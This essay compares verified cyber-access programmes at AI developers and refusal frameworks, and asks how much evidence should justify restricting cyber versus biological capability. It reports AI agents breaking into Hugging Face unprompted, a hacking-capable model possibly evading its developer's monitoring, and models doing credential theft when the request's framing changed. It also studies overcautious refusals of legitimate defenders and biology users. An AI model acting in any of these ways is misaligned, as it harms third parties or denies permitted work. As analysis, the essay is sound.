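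Access to Mythos was much narrower in April, when Anthropic selected the members of Project Glasswing. Only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security through two foundations. One was the Linux Foundation, whose head wrote that the project should give volunteer maintainers free access because cost would otherwise keep them out (Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*).

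Early admission has had lasting benefits. According to rules that Anthropic published in October, Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. Newcomers to that tier must go through the review with the US government.

### Who misses out?

Independent researchers lose the most under these rules. Neither company accepts individual applications for the level that covers exploit development, although OpenAI has given some individuals Red access as an exception. A researcher working alone may therefore pass every identity check and still be refused the help that matters most to their work.

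Volunteer maintainers are better placed, because reviewing code and writing patches rarely requires the higher access levels. Both companies still require a paid plan, and OpenAI also requires a hardware key. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months for maintainers, utilities, local governments and others with few security resources. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers.

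Foreign defenders face less predictable obstacles. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's October rules listed grounds for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access. If the US government again restricts access by nationality, a company that has seen its users' passports during identity checks could exclude only the foreign users. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut off two models for everyone because it couldn't tell who was foreign.

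Small hospitals and utilities may qualify for verified access but lack the money or staff to use it. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that high prices and changing access rules made it almost impossible for smaller companies to use the strongest US models consistently. Experts told Axios that such companies could defend themselves without those models. That is plausible where the main problem is late patching.

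These organisations can also get help through a supplier. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved firm's staff use the model on a customer's systems and hand over the finished results, so the customer doesn't need an account. OpenAI has similar partners, some of which offer incident response, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

A clinic that finds an intruder on Saturday night probably can't get verified in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, which takes about another week. The clinic's best chance is to call a firm that already has approval. Both companies warn that safeguards may block some legitimate work even for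 approved users.

Verified defenders can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found an error in its verification process, removed some individual Blue users and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of getting back in. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or say why it failed. A user who has lost every sign-in device can recover the account with a saved recovery key, but has to wait 48 hours.

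The published figures don't show how often either programme rejects honest applicants. OpenAI said in September that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. But neither company has published how many people applied, how many it turned down or how long applicants waited. Anthropic has given target review times, but not actual ones.

### What if the wrong person gets in?

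A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. In one example OpenAI published, a user asked for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and reads the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused both ordinary and Blue users. Anyone who took over a Red account could ask GPT-5.6-Cyber for the same program.

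In the earlier example of 1,000 security requests, the filter blocked 9 of 10 malicious requests and about 119 of 990 defensive ones. Suppose half of the defensive requests come from verified users and the filter exempts those users. That prevents about 59 refusals and saves defenders roughly $3,000, at half an hour per refusal. But if a thief with a stolen account gets one extra malicious request answered, and that answer raises the chance of a $200,000 break-in by more than 1.5 percentage points, the expected loss exceeds the saving. Preventing even one refusal during an attack could be worth far more than $3,000, but a thief with a working account could also make many more requests.

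This is why both companies demand so much account security. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access users connect their programs with access keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting such keys on December 15. These rules would have made things much harder for the hacker who ran a month-long campaign with keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

A dishonest employee already has a genuine account, so sign-in rules don't stop them. Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers and requires background checks, but it relies on the employer's word that they took place. It also keeps records of approved users' activity by default to look for misuse. This is a problem for responders whose logs contain patient data, unless their organisation has an exemption.

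False identities are easier to stop for individuals than for companies. An individual has to show a physical identity document and may have to take a live photograph, but a criminal could register a real company and lie about its work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile. These checks make a fake firm slower to set up, but they are also hard for a new, honest firm to pass.

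Verified access also gives AI companies the power to decide who counts as a defender, and they already disagree. Anthropic said in October that it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI names defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Both companies sell security products, so they may have to rule on applications from competitors.

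### Judging the request instead of the user

Judging requests better would also reduce mistaken refusals, including for people who never apply for verification. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose weighing how much answering a request would add to an attack against how much it would help defence. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

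Their main example asks an AI agent to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and carried out the same actions when it had another. An attacker can always write a better introduction, but stating authorisation may not help honest defenders, since requests that did so were refused more often in the Scale AI study. Linder and colleagues therefore had security experts ignore the stated purpose and rate the request on five dimensions.

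| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Meaningful, since it carries out the main steps of the theft |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the resulting harm is | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
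| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

The first three ratings estimate how useful the answer would be to an attacker. An answer helps most when it completes much of a harmful attack that the attacker lacks the skill to carry out. The last two ratings estimate the answer's value to defenders. Complexity also counts towards this value, because less expert defenders can't do difficult tasks alone. Each developer then chooses its own cut-off. The strictest sample policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse the cloud request whatever introduction came with it.

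The framework can also distinguish between requests that a rule based on topic would treat alike. Two sample requests ask how to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. A standard catalogue of attack techniques puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as lower risk, because antivirus software would probably detect any abuse, and judged it much more common among honest users. A developer could allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

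So far this is a method for writing rules, and nobody has shown that it reduces mistaken refusals in practice. Linder and colleagues refined the dimensions by having experts label sample requests and then looking for pairs that the labels failed to separate. A working filter would need to produce the ratings automatically, and they offer no way to do that. The experts sometimes disagreed, especially about how often honest users make a request, which the researchers think should be rated from real data. The method also rates each request on its own, so it can miss an attack split across several requests, like the intrusion Anthropic reported in November 2025.

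If a filter could apply the ratings reliably, it might have helped Hugging Face during its break-in. The experts rated a request to search a network log for intruders as having significant defensive benefit, and reading such a log does little to help an attacker, even when the log is full of attack code. Hugging Face would not have had to apply for access and wait for approval. But the framework can't help a penetration tester who needs the same exploit as a criminal, because the two requests have the same content. Linder and colleagues suggest combining the framework with verified access and setting a different cut-off for each level of verification.

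## Should restricting cyber capability take stronger evidence than restricting biological capability?

Verified access reduces the burden a restriction places on defenders, but a developer still has to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be (the evidential bar) before it restricts anything. The four premises about cybersecurity justify a higher bar there than in biology only if biology differs on those points, and on some of them the two fields are more alike than the argument implies.

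### When spreading knowledge helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when it makes the world safer to publish research that people could misuse. The year before, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics responded with arguments from software security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

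According to Shevlane and Dafoe, these arguments work for software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, so publishing how to make a new virus may do little to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single room. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing nuclear weapons research favours attackers even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack,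 for example by building better bunkers.

Their account of software fits a browser much better than it fits a hospital's X-ray archive or a factory's controllers, which may get patches late or never. Publishing a flaw in those systems is more like publishing the master-key trick.

An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws also differs from a report of a single flaw, because a patch can fix that flaw but can't remove the skill the model gives its users. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people, such as a program that fakes a chief executive's voice on the phone, which is hard to defend against because people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Their conclusion applies less to a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use such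 a model to find and fix them.

Their analysis weakens the premise that attackers already have strong tools. They argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made exploit code extends this zone to people with very little skill. A model that runs the attack itself would extend it in the same way, regardless of what experts could already do.

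They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasons that way, everyone publishes. They suggest asking which decision the whole field should make. AI developers reason similarly when they compare a model with its rivals. Anthropic, for example, allows searches for flaws that other widely available models can find. The comparison is sound if the other model is open-weight, because nobody can take back its release, but weaker if the model runs on a competitor's servers, because the competitor could restrict it too.

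### Why biologists are more cautious

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) studied true information that can cause harm when it spreads. They hold that uncertainty about how dangerous the information is should usually make people more cautious, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. Requiring so little evidence for caution makes sense where the possible harm is far greater than the harm done by caution, but people who want stronger evidence before restricting cyber capability deny that this is true of cybersecurity.

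One case that Lewis and colleagues discuss began in 2001, when Australian researchers who wanted to control mice altered the mousepox virus and found that it now killed vaccinated mice. Smallpox is a related virus that kills about 30% of the people it infects, so publishing the result raised the fear that somebody could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. Some experts thought publication had helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues accept that benefit, but argue that disclosure may need stronger justification when the worst case threatens civilisation.

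In 2011 two laboratories reported that H5N1 bird flu could become contagious between mammals. Their results could help a malicious person make a dangerous strain, but could also help public health workers identify which mutations to look for in wild birds. A US government advisory board recommended against publication. By 2018, 454 of the 860 people (53%) with laboratory-confirmed H5N1 had died. The true fatality rate is probably lower, because mild cases are less likely to reach a laboratory. But the 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of only about 2.5%.

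Biologists now face some of the same decisions as software researchers. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences, and this software can have weaknesses. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, warns against publishing a weakness without a patch, setting an impossible deadline for fixing it, refusing to report it without a reward, testing it on a company's system without permission, and creating a real biological hazard while exploring a hypothetical one.

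Software researchers accept milder versions of some of these practices. Google's Project Zero normally publishes a flaw after 90 days, and many companies pay for reports. A deadline puts pressure on a slow company, and if the company misses it, users can still block the attack or install the patch later. But if a dangerous DNA order gets through before the screening software is patched, the patch cannot undo it. Applying biosecurity's secrecy to software would also cause trouble, because keeping a flaw secret for years would leave users exposed to anyone who found it independently.

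### Six points of comparison

The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether each difference is a reason to require stronger or weaker evidence for restricting cyber capability than for restricting biological capability.

| Point | Cybersecurity | Biology | Bar for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive value | Defenders use the skills daily to find and repair flaws | Researchers use the knowledge to develop vaccines and drugs, which usually take years | Higher for urgent work, otherwise unclear |
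| Remedies | A patch can reach browsers in days, but some hospital and industrial systems wait months or never get one | Treatments have to be developed, tested and given to people, and some viruses have no vaccine | Higher |
| Reversibility | Victims can often restore systems, but not secrets or lives | Nobody can recall a contagious disease once it spreads | Higher |
| Worst case | Very large losses, with no known case of mass deaths | Millions of deaths | Higher |
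| Existing tools | Attackers have scanners, exploits and open-weight models | Attackers have published research and open biological tools, but still need materials and laboratory skill | Unclear |
| Tests | Researchers can attack real software on their own machines | Law and safety often limit researchers to harmless substitutes | Higher, because strong evidence is easier to get |

Attackers already have tools in biology too. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A developer could therefore argue in biology too that one more model adds little.

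The physical work is usually the harder part of a biological attack. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and carry out the procedures. These steps also give other people a chance to stop the attack, for example by screening DNA orders. A cyberattack may have no physical step. OpenAI's Astra models broke into the British government's hardest test network from start to finish, so a strong cyber capability can lead to harm more directly than a biological one. This is a reason to require less evidence for restricting cyber capability than for restricting biological capability.

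The quality of the available tests supports requiring stronger evidence for restricting cyber capability. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was dangerous to showing that it could exploit previously unknown flaws in a real browser. Biologists cannot run the equivalent experiment, because a trial of weapon-making might break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They instead measure how much a model helps with similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and developers sometimes withhold the results. A developer that demanded equally direct evidence in biology might never get it, however dangerous the model was.

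Cyber tests can still mislead. A model may have seen the answers during training, or the testers may fail to bring out everything it can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders have reportedly built better software around some models and so got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had shown.

### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows how these differences affect how much evidence a restriction should require. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm that restricting it would prevent if it is dangerous, and *D* the damage that restricting it would do if it is harmless.

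Restricting the model prevents an expected harm of *p* × *H*. It also causes an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*, because the model may be harmless. The restriction is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is larger than the expected loss, which is true when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The table applies this rule to invented numbers. The units don't matter as long as *H* and *D* have the same ones.

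| Invented case | *H* | *D* | Restrict if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great harm, cheap mistakes (biology, according to the argument) | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Smaller harm, costly mistakes (cybersecurity, according to the argument) | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Great harm, costly mistakes | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A developer who believed there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerous would restrict it in the first and third cases but release it in the second. In the second case, a dangerous model would do less harm than in the first, and restricting a safe model would hurt defenders more. The smaller harm alone would raise the probability needed to justify restriction from 1% to 9%, and the greater harm to defenders alone would raise it to 5%. In this example, the size of the harm from a dangerous model therefore matters more than the effect on defenders.

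Nobody has measured *H* or *D* for a real model, so a developer can't use the rule to set its threshold for restrictions, but the rule can help identify which disagreements matter. People whose estimates of the damage from the worst cyberattack differ by a factor of ten will usually disagree about restrictions, even if they agree about how often filters block defenders.

The choice of bar matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If good tests move *p* to 0.5% or 95%, a developer will make the same decision whether the bar is 1% or 33%.

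### When a correct restriction also hurts defenders

The simple rule leaves out a loss that comes with restricting any dual-use model. A model that is dangerous because it finds and exploits flaws is also very useful to the people who repair them, so restricting it hurts defenders even when the developer is right about the danger. This loss to defenders is *D*₁.

A correct restriction then has a net benefit of *H* − *D*₁ instead of *H*, and the bar becomes *D* / (*D* + *H* − *D*₁). With *H* = 100, *D* = 50 and *D*₁ = 60, it rises from 33% to 56%, so a developer would have to think the model was probably dangerous before restricting it. If *D*₁ were as large as *H*, the restriction would have no net benefit even if the developer were certain the model was dangerous.

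The extra loss from restriction matters much less when the possible harm is great. With *H* = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the bar stays at about 5%. Biology has its own *D*₁, because people who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. But if *H* is large enough, weak evidence still justifies restriction under the rule.

Because attack and defence use the same skills, *D* is also smaller in one common case. If a restricted model turns out to be harmless because it is no better at hacking than older ones, it would not have helped defenders much either, and they can keep using the older models while the restriction lasts. If this makes *D* 10 instead of 50, with *H* = 100 and *D*₁ = 60, the bar falls from 56% to 20%.

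If attackers and defenders use the same skills, correctly restricting a capable model takes more away from defenders, while mistakenly restricting a model that lacks those skills takes away less. The harm from a mistaken restriction, *D*, can still be large when a capable model has filters that already keep attackers out, or when the filters themselves block harmless work. Hospitals and incident responders mostly face blocked harmless work, which better filters could reduce without changing the evidence a developer requires about the model.

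### Why milder measures need less evidence

A developer has options between full release and no release. It could withhold a model from everybody, with *H* = 100, *D* = 50 and *D*₁ = 60 as before, or release the model but let only verified users write exploits with it. Suppose this milder restriction prevents 40 units of harm instead of 100, but gives up only 5 units of benefit if the model is harmless and 10 if it is dangerous. Its bar is 5 / (5 + 40 − 10), or 14%.

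With these numbers, the developer should do nothing if *p* is below 14%, restrict exploit-writing if it is between 14% and 82%, and withhold the model only if it is above 82%. The threshold for withholding was 56% when the only alternative was doing nothing, and it rises to 82% because withholding now also has to be better than the milder restriction. A developer that has a targeted safeguard with few drawbacks should therefore use it on fairly weak evidence, and require much stronger evidence before going further.

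A short restriction may need as much evidence as a long one. Holding a model back for a month instead of a year harms defenders less, but it also prevents less harm. If both fall by the same proportion, the evidence needed stays the same. The advantage of a short delay is that the developer can run more tests before deciding. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where they place a high value on information that clarifies a hazard.

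The evidence needed also depends on how easily a developer can reverse a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 text, argues that misuse of hosted models is relatively low-stakes in both fields, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. If so, *H* is smaller for a hosted model, and restricting it should take stronger evidence. The argument is weaker where the first misuse could be a disaster, as with a contagious virus, or could go unnoticed, as when spies stay hidden in a network for a year. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them.

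### What developers actually do

In 2025 three large developers added safeguards to their models although the evidence of biological danger was incomplete. Bengio and colleagues describe these decisions, and the table compares them with OpenAI's first decision about Astra.

| Model | Field | Evidence at the time | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold, but further tests might have found some | Released it with the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 |
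| OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence | Treated both as High and activated the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | Biology and chemistry | It triggered an early-warning alert for one of the company's critical capability levels | Added safeguards |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |

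The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed this approach. The company could strengthen a model's safeguards while it was still assessing what the model could do, and return to the ordinary safeguards if the model turned out to be far enough below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025, the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk and was strengthening them for defensive security work (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). By August 2026, it had rated several models High for hacking, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

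OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, describes this as a general practice. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. The framework makes no exception for cybersecurity. None of these decisions or texts requires stronger evidence for cyber capability than for biological capability.

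OpenAI does seem to set a higher capability threshold for cybersecurity than for biology. A model rates High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice, but in cybersecurity it has to remove bottlenecks, for instance by automating attacks. The commentary on OpenAI's 2025 text objects that a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it automates their work.

The lowest levels of the *Frontier Governance Framework* differ in a similar way. A model can give "material technical assistance" to active cyber operations that use known methods and still be at the lowest cyber level. The lowest biological level covers only minimal advantages over public sources, or minor help to experts. OpenAI must be equally sure in both fields that a model has reached a threshold, but the cyber threshold is further from ordinary capability, so fewer models may reach it. The thresholds could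 therefore already include some of the extra caution about restricting cyber capability that a demand for stronger evidence is meant to add.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter about cybersecurity than biology in one respect. A model at the High cyber level also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. The biological High level has no such requirement. OpenAI reasons that a model good enough at hacking might get past the company's own monitoring, which would make every other kind of danger harder to detect.

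The threshold for serious harm is the same in both fields, but cyberattacks reach it more easily through financial losses than through deaths. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. By Johansmeyer's figures, several computer worms have caused more than $1 billion in losses, although none reached the threshold in OpenAI's older framework.

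Anthropic's safeguards differ more in their breadth. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to an older model. In cybersecurity it aimed to allow defensive work, though with the wide safety margin described earlier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the broad block by the potentially catastrophic harm from misuse. By then, the company's own assessments had found that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology.

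Anthropic has also been very strict about hacking. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had increased so much. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company considered its top models too risky for the public because they could outperform people at some hacking tasks. With *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now treats hacking and biology much alike, with a separate verification programme for each.

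### Could extreme losses remove the difference?

Even a small chance of catastrophe can greatly raise the average harm and so lower the bar for restriction. Suppose that releasing a dangerous cyber model would normally cause 100 units of harm, but had a 1% chance of causing 100,000. The average harm would be about 1,100, and with *D* = 50 the bar would fall from 33% to about 4%. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, the average would be about 200 and the bar would be 20%.

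Nobody has the data to show which of those two chances is right. The record of cyber catastrophes covers less than 30 years, and models that can attack well-protected systems by themselves have existed for hardly any of that time. Johansmeyer would probably choose the smaller chance, because he thinks most cyber damage is reversible. Somebody who takes the Lloyd's scenario of a multi-trillion-dollar loss seriously would choose the larger one and want to restrict cyber models on much weaker evidence.

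Even if this objection is right, restricting cyber capability may still take stronger evidence than restricting biological capability, but not necessarily strong evidence. Biology's worst cases are probably even worse than cybersecurity's, so counting extreme outcomes lowers the bar for both fields. If biology's bar fell to 0.1% and cybersecurity's to 4%, the cyber bar would still be 40 times as high, but it would be low enough to justify restricting many models whose danger nobody had proved.

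### What if the attacker is the AI?

The four premises concern people who misuse a model, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone misusing them. The tools criminals already have are irrelevant in such a case, and filters on customers' requests would not have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions that followed. The company isolated the machines that run code written by its models, limited their internet access and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.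 Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

OpenAI reports that these measures brought great cost and delay to its research, and it estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But the developer bears most of this cost, and no hospital technician's request is refused. Defenders lose mainly because new models arrive later. *D* is therefore much smaller for these measures than for a filter that blocks incident response. The harm they are meant to prevent could also include an attack that nobody intended to start.

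Containing a model during development should therefore require little evidence, perhaps as little as in biology. This doesn't justify refusing to read a customer's security logs on little evidence, because refusing has different downsides and does nothing to contain an agent in a laboratory.

### What false positives cost in biology

The argument also assumes that mistaken restrictions do little harm in biology. Anthropic's broad block on Fable 5 affected people trying to understand their lab results or symptoms, as well as students with ordinary biology questions. In August 2026 the company rewrote its classifier's rules, added detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

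If the requests were otherwise similar, about 17 of every 20 earlier blocks stopped questions that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses. It is still good evidence that the first version was much broader than necessary. Anthropic knew it would be too broad but chose it because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

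Most of these users probably lost little, because the older model could still answer them, but professional researchers lost more. After the August change, Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made it unusable for professional biology and drug development. Separating dangerous research from useful research is hard because medicines can begin with dangerous material. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

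Too much caution can also weaken defences against biological threats. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent anyone from making the toxin, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have let scientists assess the risk sooner without creating an unacceptable danger.

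Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the general benefits of research, such as new medicines, out of their security analysis. A developer deciding whether to restrict a biological model has to count them as part of *D*. If this raises *D* from 10 to 100 in the first invented case, with *H* still at 1,000, the bar rises from 1% to 9%. To reach the 33% of the cybersecurity case, *D* would have to be 500, or half of the harm that restricting a dangerous model would prevent. The loss from blocked questions about laboratory results is far below that, but the loss from a long delay to an important drug might reach it.
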